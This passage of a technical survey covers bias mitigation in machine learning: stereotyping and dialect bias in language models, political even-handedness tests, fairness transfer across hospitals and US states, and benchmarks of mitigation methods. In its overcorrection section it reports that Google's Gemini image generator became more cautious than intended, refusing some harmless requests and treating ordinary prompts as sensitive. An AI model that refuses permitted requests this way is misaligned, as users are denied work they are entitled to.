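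Results on newer models are mixed. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) compares questions that name a group with questions that only hint at it through typical characteristics. When the question didn't contain enough information to answer it, all eight open-weight models (those that anyone can download) gave more stereotyped answers if the group was only hinted at. Three closed models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, had almost the same bias score either way, but they often picked an answer when they should have declined to. Gemini's accuracy fell from 97% to 76%, and the other two models' accuracy fell further. All three are the small, cheap versions of their families, so the result may not hold for the strongest models.

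Dialect prejudice has been harder to reduce. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4-class model rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. All three rated African American English as less articulate and less sophisticated. The gaps mostly grew when a model rated both versions together, by an average of about 52% for DeepSeek-V3, which is worrying because a recruiter would use a model to compare candidates. Labelling the dialects further widened the side-by-side gaps for two of the models. The researchers say this contradicts Hofmann's team, but that team named the speakers' race rather than their dialect, so both findings could be right.

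They also tried to remove the bias by fine-tuning Llama on paired tweets, training it to give each tweet in African American English the score it had given the standard version. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gap shrank for about half of the traits, although the paper is inconsistent about which ones. In side-by-side comparisons, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. Instructing the model to be fair sometimes worked better, but the results depended heavily on the wording.

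### Political even-handedness

Many political questions have no correct answer to use as a label, so a developer has to decide what a fair answer looks like. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists traits that the company wants the model to have, such as answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit these traits, and puts similar rules in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. In an update before the 2026 US midterm elections, Anthropic still described this training as how it makes the model even-handed.

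To measure the result, Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides, such as one to argue for Democratic healthcare policy and one to argue for the Republican alternative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether both answers were equally detailed, engaged and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic tested GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt and the others with one, which may have affected the ranking.

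GPT-5 agreed with Claude's grades on 92% of individual pairs, even though Claude's own answers were among those it graded. Human graders agreed with each other on 85%. The largest disagreement between the two models was over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. People disagree about whether such evasion counts as neutrality. OpenAI's test, published in October 2025, also treats it as bias when a model presents political opinions as its own or amplifies a user's charged language.

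Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias. Under its rules, models should be factually accurate on every topic and give several perspectives where there is no consensus. Somebody must therefore decide which questions are settled, and partisans often disagree about that. A model that argued each side's best case with equal force would score well on the paired test even where the evidence strongly favours one side.

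In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies not to buy AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", as Fortune (2025) reports. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to reliable AI. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology. In the administration's view, training an image generator to show as many female as male chief executives may add bias, whereas Alabdulmohsin and colleagues would say it removes bias.

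### Overcorrection

The order's main example was Google's Gemini, an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. In February 2024, users found that it produced pictures of Black and Asian people as German soldiers of the Second World War and as founders of the United States. It also refused some requests for pictures of white people. Within weeks of launching the feature, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people.

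Prabhakar Raghavan, the Google executive responsible, gave two causes. The company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since users worldwide might ask for a football player or someone walking a dog. But it hadn't allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and treated harmless requests as sensitive.

The first mistake amounts to using one target share $\pi$ for every request. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues leave $\pi$ open because the right value depends on the context, and they expect a model to favor no group only where it has no relevant evidence. Equal shares of men and women are a defensible choice for "A ceo", since the prompt doesn't specify sex, but "A German soldier in 1943" contains a lot of information about who should be in the picture. A developer who wants variety for the first request and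 accuracy for the second has to train and test on both kinds of request.

Overcorrection also occurs in hiring, where it is harder to see. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the wording of job advertisements and found that models favoured non-white candidates over white ones when an advertisement used inclusive language, but put them at a disadvantage when it used coded language about cultural fit. An audit that averaged over both kinds of advertisement could find almost no gap. Stronger training in favour of non-white candidates might fix the bias against them while worsening the bias in their favour.

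## Whether mitigation holds in new populations

Developers usually test a fairness method on held-out people from the same source as the training data, but the finished model may be used at another hospital or in another state. To study this, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, one for every combination of four tasks, four protected attributes, six training methods, 12 settings and three random seeds. The tasks were to identify X-rays showing fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart or no sign of disease. The methods were standard training, resampling, Group DRO, ordinary adversarial removal, class-conditional adversarial removal and averaging a network's weights over the course of training. The researchers then tested the networks on five other X-ray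 collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

Their fairness gap is the difference between groups in how often the model misses disease. They measure this with the false negative rate for the three diseases and the false positive rate for "no finding", because a false positive there is a sick patient whom the model calls healthy.

Mitigation worked on the Boston data. Standard training left gaps of up to 30 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. For enlarged hearts, the age gap was 20 points, and Group DRO and adversarial removal closed it while keeping the AUC about the same. But on the "no finding" task, models with smaller gaps in missed disease between age groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration, with a correlation of −0.85.

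A model's AUC in Boston was a good guide to its AUC at the other hospitals, but the same was not true of its fairness. For each of the 16 pairs of task and attribute, Yang and colleagues correlated the models' fairness gaps in Boston with their gaps elsewhere. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age, for example, but −0.50 for a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race. It was negative in five pairs, meaning that models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and positive but below 0.5 in three more.

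In the other eight pairs, a developer who picked a fair model in Boston would usually have got one of the fairer models elsewhere too. But a high correlation means only that the models rank in roughly the same order of fairness, and every gap could still be larger in the new place. Half of the pairs involve race, which only the Californian collection records, so for those pairs "elsewhere" means a single hospital.

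### Splitting a new gap into its parts

A little algebra shows where a gap at a new hospital comes from. Let $E_w$ and $E_m$ be the error rates for women and men at home, and $E'_w$ and $E'_m$ the rates at the new hospital. Adding and subtracting the home rates gives

$$E'_w - E'_m = (E_w - E_m) + \big[(E'_w - E_w) - (E'_m - E_m)\big].$$

When a model is used in a new population, the performance gap between groups equals the gap in the original population plus the difference in how much performance each group loses in the change. Mitigation in the original population acts on the original gap and may not affect the difference in losses.

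Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model trained on the Californian X-rays (CheXpert) and tested on the Boston ones (MIMIC). The model predicted "no finding", so a false positive was a missed disease. In California, the false positive rate was almost the same for women and men. In Boston, it rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which left the rate 3.2 points higher for women.

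The paper reports a gap of −0.1 points in California. This fits the other figures if the minus sign means that women already had the slightly higher rate, since 0.1 + (3.9 − 0.8) = 3.2. If their rate had been lower, the new gap would be about 3.0, and rounding is unlikely to explain the difference from 3.2. Either way, nearly all of the gap in Boston came from the move.

The formula always holds, but it doesn't explain why the move hurt women more. The preprint *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) traces the rise to a change in the model's operating point, its balance between missed disease and false alarms. A hospital may be able to correct some of that by choosing a new cut-off using data from its own patients. It should also check the change for each sex separately, because if the false positive rate had risen by 3.9 points for both, the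 gap would still be close to zero even though the model would be worse for everybody.

### When only the base rates change

Theory can predict which fairness measures will still hold in a new population if we know what changes. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study the case in which a disease becomes more common in one group, but the sick and healthy people in that group each look the same as before. In symbols, $P(X \mid Y, A)$ stays fixed while each group's base rate $\pi_g$ may change.

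A classifier with fixed cut-offs then keeps its true positive rate $t_g$ and false positive rate $f_g$ in every group, because each of these rates looks at people with only one label. Equalized odds therefore survives exactly. So does worst-group accuracy if the groups are combinations of attribute and label, as in research on shortcuts. Approval rates do change, because they mix the two labels:

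$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = g) = \pi_g\, t_g + (1-\pi_g)\, f_g$$

Take the classifier that approves 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified job applicants in both groups. Group A's base rate stays at 60%, so the classifier approves 56% of that group, and 86% of those it approves are qualified. The table shows what happens as group B's base rate changes from its original 30%:

| Group B's base rate | Equalized odds gap | Group B's approval rate | Share of approved group B applicants who are qualified |
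|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 26% | 31% |
| 30% | 0 | 38% | 63% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 80% |

Nobody has touched the classifier, but its parity gap ranges from 30 points to 6. The meaning of an approval changes even more. Asiaee and Aryan prove that an informative classifier with demographic parity keeps it after the base rates change only if

$$(t_A - f_A)\,\Delta\pi_A = (t_B - f_B)\,\Delta\pi_B,$$

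where $\Delta\pi_g$ is the change in group $g$'s base rate. For the classifier here, both base rates would have to move by the same number of points, which would be a coincidence. In their simulations, the equalized odds gap stayed at about 0.03 however much the base rates moved, while the parity gap rose from nearly zero to over 0.2. Parikh and colleagues' models, which lost parity but not equalized odds when base rates diverged, behaved in the same way.

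If the assumption holds, a developer can also work out the new base rate before any outcomes are known, by solving the approval formula for $\pi_g$:

$$\pi_g = \frac{P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = g) - f_g}{t_g - f_g}$$

Suppose the firm notices that it now approves 50% of group B instead of 38%. The new base rate is (0.5 − 0.2)/0.6 = 50%. The firm can update each applicant's score by multiplying the score's odds by the ratio of the new base rate's odds to the old base rate's odds. That ratio is 7/3, so a score of 0.7 becomes 0.84. Asiaee and Aryan's method estimates the new base rates from unlabelled data in a similar way, corrects the scores and sets a separate cut-off for each group so that approval rates match.

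They tried this on the census income data after changing the groups' base rates to 15% and 40%. The parity gap fell from 18.9 points to 1.3, and accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%. In a simulation, restoring parity widened the equalized odds gap from 0.03 to about 0.15. Choosing separate cut-offs on the old scores restored parity almost as well there, so the correction contributed little. The method also requires each person's group at decision time, which for an American employer's tests conflicts with the ban on different cut-offs by race or sex.

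A bigger problem is that nobody can verify the assumption without labels from the new population. Suppose a website teaches members of group B to write stronger applications, but their qualifications stay the same. The firm's approval rate for group B would rise just as before, and the formula would give a higher base rate even though the true one hadn't changed. Like Parikh and colleagues, the researchers created their shifts by resampling people with known labels, so their experiments couldn't reveal this weakness.

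### When several things change at once

Yang and colleagues measured gaps in error rates, which a change in base rates alone should not affect. In the California-to-Boston example, the share of X-rays with no finding rose from 10% to 40%, but with a fixed cut-off, this alone would have left the false positive rates unchanged for both sexes. Either the cut-off moved, or the sick patients' X-rays differed in ways that changed the model's scores. The second is quite likely, since "sick" covers many diseases and two hospitals will rarely see the same mix of them.

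Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, set out more general conditions. Write $S$ for the setting, such as the old or the new hospital. If a model uses inputs $X$, its parity gap is certain to survive when $X \perp S \mid A$, meaning that each group's inputs have the same distribution in both places. Its equalized odds gap is certain to survive when $X \perp S \mid Y, A$, which compares only people who share a group and a label. Some consequences of these two conditions are:

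| What differs in the new setting | Demographic parity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Only the groups' shares of the population | Survives | Survives |
| Base rates within groups, as in Asiaee and Aryan | Usually fails | Survives |
| Only the rule by which people assign labels | Survives | Can fail |
| The camera or scanner | Can fail | Can fail |

In practice, new populations differ from the original one in more than one way at once. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to recognise skin conditions on 12,024 cases from an online dermatology service in two US states. They counted a prediction as correct if the condition was among the model's top three guesses. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on American patients and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

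To find out what had changed, the researchers diagrammed which variables cause which. They then compared each variable across the two countries after reweighting the data so that the variable's causes matched. For example, they balanced age and sex before comparing disease rates. The Colombian patients were older, some diseases were more or less common among patients of the same age and sex, and the images differed even for the same disease. Older women with one common kind of growth, for instance, typically had three photographs in the American data and five in the Colombian data. No row of the table describes a move between populations that differ in these ways, and none of the conditions held.

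Their second case used data from a single Boston hospital. They trained a model on 17,641 patients in general intensive care units to predict who would stay more than three days, then tested it on 10,442 patients in the hospital's heart units. The age groups the model served worse differed between the two settings, although the largest accuracy gap between age groups was about seven points in both. Patients aged 45 to 64 were among the worse served in the general units and among the better served in the heart units, a change that comparing only the size of the gap would miss.

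The researchers then adjusted the model's predictions to satisfy equalized odds between age groups in the general units, where the equalized odds gap fell to almost zero and the accuracy gap to 0.8 points. In the heart units, the equalized odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.16 and the accuracy gap from about 7 points to 11.4. The adjustment was made to a finished model, so this isn't direct evidence about training methods. But a constraint applied during training is also fitted to the original patients, and nothing in the two conditions suggests it would hold up better in new ones.

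One proposed remedy is to keep only inputs that satisfy the conditions. In the intensive care example, no input did, so the model would have had no inputs left. Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting some data early from the places where the model will be used, and monitoring its fairness after it goes into service. Their tests can miss a difference when there are few patients, so finding none doesn't prove there is none. Retraining with the new data may not help every group. Tan and colleagues found that adding patients helped some groups and hurt others. Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration didn't require developers to test clinical models at outside hospitals.

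### Choosing a model without data from the new hospital

Developers often have to choose a model before seeing any patients from the new hospital. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for making this choice. They first dropped models whose AUC in Boston was more than 5% below that of the best standard model. Then, for each of 42 combinations of outside collection, task and attribute, they measured how much larger the chosen model's gap was than the smallest gap among the candidates.

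On average, gaps elsewhere were smaller when the developer chose the model whose representation revealed least about patients' groups than when the developer chose the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods compared, ordinary adversarial removal did best.

The size of this advantage is less certain than the paper suggests. Its p-values are as low as $10^{-117}$, which a rank-sum test on 42 settings cannot produce. The test presumably counted 1,000 random resamplings of the same results as separate observations. The 42 settings aren't independent either, since 16 of them come from the Californian collection. And an average advantage over many settings doesn't guarantee an advantage at any particular new hospital.

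The finding also seems to contradict Parikh and colleagues, who argue that removing group information can create bias, and the related proof that removing all of it cannot help on data like the training data. I think differences in how much information each team removed explain most of the apparent conflict.

Yang and colleagues looked for the model with the least group information among those that still diagnosed well, and such a model can still contain a lot of it. They also measured that information with logistic regression, which detects only linear traces. Using stronger probes, Parikh and colleagues could still recover patients' sex from X-ray models after adversarial training. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) likewise reports that erasing linear traces from chest X-ray models leaves information that nonlinear probes recover. The models that did best at other hospitals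 had therefore probably lost only part of their information about patients' groups.

The two teams also agree more on X-rays than their conclusions suggest. Parikh and colleagues saw the worst harm on tabular data, whereas partly removing group information helped on X-rays. They advise against full independence unless base rates are nearly equal, but not against removing group information that a diagnosis doesn't need.

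Some demographic information may also transfer less well to new sites than the rest. Avci and Achara (2026), in *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI*, separated brain scans into anatomy and contrast, which depends on how the scanner took the image. Most of the information about age, sex and race was in the anatomy. The contrast held a weaker signal that was specific to each dataset and didn't carry over to other sites. A diagnostic model couldn't rely on that signal at a new hospital, so removing it should reduce accuracy only a little. Removing the anatomical signal could reduce accuracy a lot, for instance where age affects the disease. But Avci and Achara predicted patients' characteristics rather than diagnoses, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

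Yang and colleagues also did not show that less group information causes smaller gaps. The two were correlated across models, at 0.59 to 0.82 in the examples they give, but a setting that reduces overfitting could lower both. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) proposes a more direct check on frozen medical models. The check erases age from the representation, measures how much the disease prediction worsens, and uses patients matched on age to help distinguish a shortcut from biology that age and disease share.

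### Income predictions across US states

Comparing census data across states allows a test on far more people than most hospitals can supply. *Retiring Adult* (2021) introduced census-based datasets to replace the old income data. Some of its experiments examine how much the effect of a fairness method varies between states, and what happens when a model trained on one state or year is applied to another. Race makes this a hard test because, as *Context matters for fairness* (2022) points out, states differ much more in racial make-up than in age or sex.

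Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, trained models on 80,000 Californians and tested them in 11 other states, where white people made up between 68% and 95% of residents. Their own method starts from the overall rate of positive predictions. If group B makes up a share $s$ of the population and the groups' positive rates are $r_A$ and $r_B$, the overall rate is

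$$P(s) = r_A + s\,(r_B - r_A).$$

The original applicant classifier, with rates of 80% and 20%, approves 62% of all applicants when group B is 30% of them and 50% when it is half. The slope of this line is the parity gap, so a classifier with parity has the same overall rate whatever the population looks like. Taturyan and colleagues train many logistic regressions on data reweighted to different values of $s$, then mix them so that $P(s)$ stays close to a target $t$. Averaged over the values of $s$, the squared distance from the target is

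$$E\big[(P(s)-t)^2\big] = (r_B - r_A)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(s) + \big(E[P(s)] - t\big)^2.$$

Limiting it therefore limits the parity gap and also keeps the overall rate near $t$, which they set to the average prediction of a standard model in California. The table gives results in the 11 states. The accuracy and the gap between groups are averages, and the last column is for the worst state:

| Method | Accuracy | Gap in positive rates, in points | Distance of the overall rate from the target, in points |
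|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 75.1% | 12.2 | 3.2 |
| Reductions method | 76.0% | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| Adjusting decisions after training | 75.3% | 4.0 | 6.9 |
| Taturyan and colleagues' method | 76.4% | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| Shifty | 65.1% | 0.6 | 40.3 |

Ordinary mitigation remained partly effective in other states. The researchers had set the reductions method to keep each group's rate in California within one point of the overall rate. In the other states, the groups' rates were 7.9 points apart, much more than that limit allows but a third less than with standard training, with no loss of accuracy. The results for equal opportunity were similar. The gap in true positive rates was 8.1 points with standard training, 3.6 with the reductions method and 2.2 with the new method.

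The new method's clearest advantage is in the last column, which measures how steady the overall rate is, not fairness between groups. Whether a steady rate is desirable depends on the use, because a richer state should have more people with a high predicted income. The researchers also chose the method's settings using three further states, which gave it some advantage. Its theory assumes that only the groups' shares change, but the states differ in other ways, so the overall rate still drifted. On the older census data, the method reached the smallest parity gaps but lost more accuracy than its rivals.

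A stronger fairness guarantee can greatly reduce accuracy. Shifty looks for a model that will stay within a fairness limit even if the population changes in unknown ways, and returns no model if it can't find one. It had by far the smallest gaps, but its accuracy was ten points below standard training. When the researchers used equal opportunity as the fairness criterion, Shifty's true positive rate in the worst state was 60 points from the target, so it probably predicted a low income for nearly everyone.

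## Whether mitigation carries over to other tasks, datasets and models

Researchers who propose a fairness method usually test it on a few datasets, against competing methods that they tuned themselves. Benchmarks are better evidence of whether the gains carry over to a different task, because one team runs many methods under the same conditions.

### Benchmarks that test many methods

*MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) compared standard training with ten mitigation methods, including resampling, Group DRO, separate output heads and several kinds of adversarial removal. The researchers trained over 7,000 models on ten medical image datasets, including chest X-rays, skin photographs and brain scans. For each combination of dataset and protected attribute, they ranked the methods by the AUC of the worst-off group, the gap in AUC between groups and overall AUC. No method ranked significantly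 higher than standard training on any of these measures, either on data like the training data or on images from another hospital or scanner.

This doesn't prove that the methods are useless. With $k$ methods and $N$ comparisons, the test that Zong and colleagues used calls a difference between two average ranks significant only if it is at least

$$q\,\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}},$$

where $q$ is about 3.2 for 11 methods. If the test used all 20 combinations of dataset and attribute, one method had to rank about 3.4 places above another on average. A small but steady improvement could easily miss that. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over part of its training and needs no group labels, came first for both worst-group and overall AUC without reaching significance.

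AUC also doesn't reflect some effects of fairness methods. It measures how well a model ranks a group's sick patients above its healthy ones, so adding the same amount to every score in that group doesn't change the group's AUC. A success like closing the age gap in the Boston X-ray experiments would therefore hardly affect MEDFAIR's rankings.

Han, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *FFB*, ran 45,079 experiments, mostly on tables and photographs of faces, and measured the gaps that the methods are designed to close. Most methods could close them. A stronger penalty generally gave a smaller gap, usually at some cost in accuracy. The best compromise came from a penalty on the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which few papers had used as a baseline:

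$$\text{HSIC} = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)$$

The matrix $K$ contains the similarity of the predictions for each pair of the $n$ people, $L$ contains the similarity of their protected attributes, and $H$ subtracts averages. The penalty is near zero if people with similar predictions are no more likely than others to share a group. It worked less well on images. Adversarial debiasing gave inconsistent results throughout, and raising its strength did not reliably reduce the gap.

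Criscuolo, Salnitri and Martinenghi (2026), in *FAIR-CARE*, tested 12 methods with six kinds of model on seven health datasets. They ran 792 distinct experiments, which they report as 69,696 configurations by counting every measure separately. The best method depended on the fairness measure and on how skewed the data were. Among methods that alter the data, Kamiran and Calders's reweighing came first only on the most balanced dataset, where standard training was already fair by most of the 11 measures. Optimised preprocessing, which edits both inputs and labels, came first on the others. Most differences between methods were not statistically significant.

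The effects of ordinary engineering practices on fairness vary just as much. In *Fairness on a Budget, Across the Board*, Parziale, Voria and colleagues carried out 5,940 training runs to test whether practices such as rescaling inputs, filling in missing values or adding random noise make models fairer. For a random forest that predicted reoffending, adding noise brought the ratio of positive rates between racial groups within 0.11 of equality, while the other practices left it 0.50 to 0.99 away. But for logistic regression that predicted incomes from census data, noise left an average gap of 35 points between the error rates of different races, compared with 4.5 to 12 points for the other practices.

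The results of these benchmarks are consistent when the two aims are considered separately. It is usually possible to close a chosen gap, but it is much harder to serve the worst-off group better than carefully tuned standard training does, and no method does so reliably across datasets.

### How a comparison produces a winner

As on Waterbirds, tuning standard training for the worst group can achieve the gains that papers credit to a fairness method. Zong and colleagues trained standard models with many settings and compared three rules for choosing among them. Models chosen by the worst group's AUC had an average rank of about 1.5 out of 3 on that measure, significantly better than the 2.5 or so for models chosen by overall AUC. Choosing by the worst group's AUC did not significantly lower overall AUC.

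Leaving every method at its default settings can also favour some methods over others. Criscuolo and colleagues mostly used the defaults, but the prototype method from Zemel's team performed so badly that they had to tune it by hand. Optimised preprocessing handled large datasets poorly, so they gave it only the five inputs most closely related to the label. With those inputs, it lowered a model's accuracy on one Alzheimer's dataset from 83.7% to 71.4%. A model with less information about people has fewer ways to treat groups differently, so some of this method's success in reducing bias may come from the missing inputs.

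Chance affects fairness results most in small datasets. Han and colleagues trained standard models ten times with different random seeds and data splits. In a German credit dataset of 1,000 people, the gap in positive predictions between men and women averaged 7.4 points, with a standard deviation of 4.4. Suppose we compare one run of a method that has no effect with one run of standard training. The difference between the two gaps has a standard deviation of about 6.2 points, so the method will look at least five points fairer about one time in five. Trying several settings and reporting the best makes such false improvements more likely. On tabular and image data, gaps also fluctuated more than accuracy during training, so a researcher could stop when the gap happened to be small. Han and colleagues recommend deciding in advance to stop when the step size has shrunk to a set level.

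Whether a dataset seems suitable for studying bias mitigation can depend on the fairness measure. Han and colleagues advise against using a US employment dataset to study gender bias because its parity gap is only 0.6 points. But its equalized odds gap is 10.8 points and hardly varies between runs, so a researcher interested in error rates would still have a large gap to reduce.

Iurada, Bucci and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Meets Cross-Domain Learning*, give an example in which two models start from the same biased baseline:

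| | Baseline | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, better-served group | 100% | 100% | 79.1% |
| Accuracy, worse-served group | 50% | 70.4% | 79.1% |
| Gap, in points | 50 | 29.6 | 0 |
| Distance from perfect accuracy for both | 50 | 29.6 | 29.6 |
| Harmonic fairness | 50 | 54.6 | 51.8 |

Model 2 scores better on the gap and on worst-group accuracy, and the two tie on distance. Model 1 scores better on harmonic fairness, which the researchers designed to penalise levelling down. They define it as $xy/(x+y)$, where $x$ is 100 plus the reduction in the gap and $y$ is 100 plus the change in the better-served group's accuracy. Each ranking is valid, but they reflect different views of how much the better-served group may lose.

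Some summary scores are misleading, however. Parziale and colleagues divide the loss in performance by the change in the fairness gap to find practices whose fairness gains justify the lost performance. This ratio is −0.2 both when accuracy falls by 2 points and the gap falls by 10, and when accuracy rises by 2 points and the gap grows by 10. The researchers advise looking at the two changes separately.

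### Adjusting thresholds after training

Most benchmarks compare training methods, but a developer could also keep the trained model unchanged and adjust its decision cut-offs. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed this in 2016 to equalise error rates, using a separate cut-off for each group and some randomness where necessary. Many later papers reported better compromises between fairness and accuracy.

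Cruz and Hardt (2024), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested those reports by evaluating thousands of models on tabular data. Adjusting the cut-offs of an accurate standard model matched or beat every other method they could run. They blame the earlier results on two flaws. Papers often compared methods built on different underlying models, so a fairness method could win just because its underlying model was more accurate. Papers also compared methods that left gaps of different sizes between groups. To correct for both, Cruz and Hardt take a model trained for fairness and find the group-specific cut-offs that minimise its errors without any fairness constraint. This "unprocessing" shows how accurate the underlying model is, so all the methods can be compared from the same starting point.

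If a score already contains all the information in the inputs about the label, retraining can't improve on choosing the right cut-offs. In the job applicant example, suppose the firm keeps its original classifier but approves only a random 71% of group A's strong applications. In group B it approves all the strong ones and a random 37.5% of the weak ones. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 67% and a false positive rate of 43%, and the firm makes 380 mistakes. The best class-conditional representation gives the same figures but requires a new encoder.

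That condition often fails outside tabular data. A network that recognises waterbirds by the water behind them has discarded information about the bird. Retraining the last layer can recover that information, but changing the cut-off cannot. The comparison also assumes that the developer knows each person's group when making a decision, may lawfully use it and can trust the recorded labels.

Even on tabular data, the best method can depend on the measure. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on reoffending data in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*. Adjusting decisions after training cut the parity gap between racial groups from 28.7 points to 2.4, but accuracy fell from 64.6% to 60.5%. A method that changes the training data left a larger gap of 8.0 points, but accuracy was 64.3%.

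### From a base model to its uses

Thousands of systems may start from one pretrained language model. Removing bias from that model once would take far less work than doing so for each system, if the benefit lasted through further training.

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) altered the stereotypes in a pretrained language model and then fine-tuned it for two tasks, predicting people's occupations from their biographies and detecting toxic comments. Reducing the stereotypes before fine-tuning did little to reduce unequal treatment afterwards. Bias in the fine-tuning data explained the unequal treatment better. Pretraining still mattered, though, because simple changes to how often groups and labels occurred together in the fine-tuning data didn't remove the unequal treatment either.

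Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) had reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They reduced bias while fine-tuning a model on one task, such as detecting hate speech, and then fine-tuned the result on another. The resulting models were less biased than models trained without the first step.

Steed's team changed general associations in the base model, which then learned each task's own associations. Jin's team instead changed how a model used information in an actual task, for instance its tendency to treat a minority group's name as a sign of hate speech. The same correction could help with later tasks.

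A simplified calculation shows how both results can be right. Let $\theta$ be a model's reliance on gender, $\theta_0$ its value before fine-tuning and $\theta^\star$ the value that fits the new data best. If the loss is a simple bowl with curvature $c$, then after $T$ steps of size $\eta$

$$\theta_T = \theta^\star + (1-\eta c)^T\,(\theta_0 - \theta^\star).$$

With $\eta c = 0.01$, less than 1% of the original difference is left after 500 steps, so upstream mitigation has almost no effect. If the new data contain little information about gender and $\eta c$ is 0.0001, 95% is left. Mitigation should therefore last when undoing it would barely reduce the loss on the new task. Neither team measured this directly, and the losses of real networks are more complicated.

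Newer language models can often do a new task from a prompt alone, without further training. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models CVs and had them decide whom to interview. With simple prompts, an instruction not to discriminate removed the bias. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12%. The bias consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. It appeared in both open models and commercial ones such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and there was no sign of it in the models' written reasoning.

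The researchers then edited the open models' internal numbers while they ran. They found a direction $u$ (a vector of length 1) that separates, say, Black from white candidates, and replaced each internal vector $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h\cdot u)\,u + m\,u,$$

where $m$ is a fixed neutral value. Everyone then has the same value along that direction. The gaps fell below 2.5% in every setting and usually below 1%, although the direction came from a simple artificial dataset. This isn't a training method, and nobody can apply it to a commercial model without access to its internals. But it transferred to realistic prompts where the instruction failed, probably because it acts on how the model represents the candidate, whatever the surrounding text says.

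Mitigation in English can also help in other languages. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning for Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained a small multilingual model on English preferences alone, and the share of toxic continuations fell from 46.8% to 3.9% across 17 languages. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, found that mitigation in English could also reduce stereotyping in other languages. The benefit tended to be larger for languages that were common in the pretraining data, and the models often wrote less well in languages other than English afterwards.

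### From one attribute to another

Reducing one bias can increase another, which is a problem because developers rarely have labels for every attribute that matters. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) describes pictures of city and country cars with two planted shortcuts, the background and a nearby object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Each shortcut matched the type of car in 95% of the training pictures. Methods that reduced reliance on one shortcut tended to increase reliance on the other.

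The arithmetic makes this unsurprising. If the shortcuts are otherwise unrelated, a picture in which both indicate a city car shows one with a probability of

$$\frac{0.95^2}{0.95^2 + 0.05^2} = 99.7\%.$$

A model that uses one shortcut then gains little from using the other. Once the developer balances the backgrounds, the background no longer helps predict the label, and using the object becomes the easiest way to lower the loss. A developer who measured only the model's reliance on the background would conclude that the mitigation had worked. The same could happen with protected attributes. For example, a model that stopped using signs of a patient's sex might rely more on signs of age.

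Reducing bias related to one attribute sometimes reduces bias related to another, but the reverse doesn't always hold. Iurada and colleagues trained models to recognise bags under the eyes in celebrity photographs while ignoring gender, and the models also became fairer across age groups. Training models to ignore age did not make them fairer across genders with any method they tried. The experiment covers one facial feature in one dataset, and the researchers don't explain the asymmetry. Developers therefore can't assume that a treatment for one attribute will also work for a seemingly similar one.

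### Tasks without a yes-or-no answer

Some systems produce a direction, a set of points or an outline, and each kind of output needs its own measure of fairness. Akgül, Şahin and Kalkan studied software that estimates where a person is looking from a picture of their face, which some cars use to check that drivers are paying attention. In Akgül, Şahin and Kalkan (2026), in *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation*, the error is the angle between the estimated and the true direction of gaze. To compare two groups, they use the area between the groups' error curves:

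$$W = \int \big|E_a(\tau) - E_b(\tau)\big|\,d\tau$$

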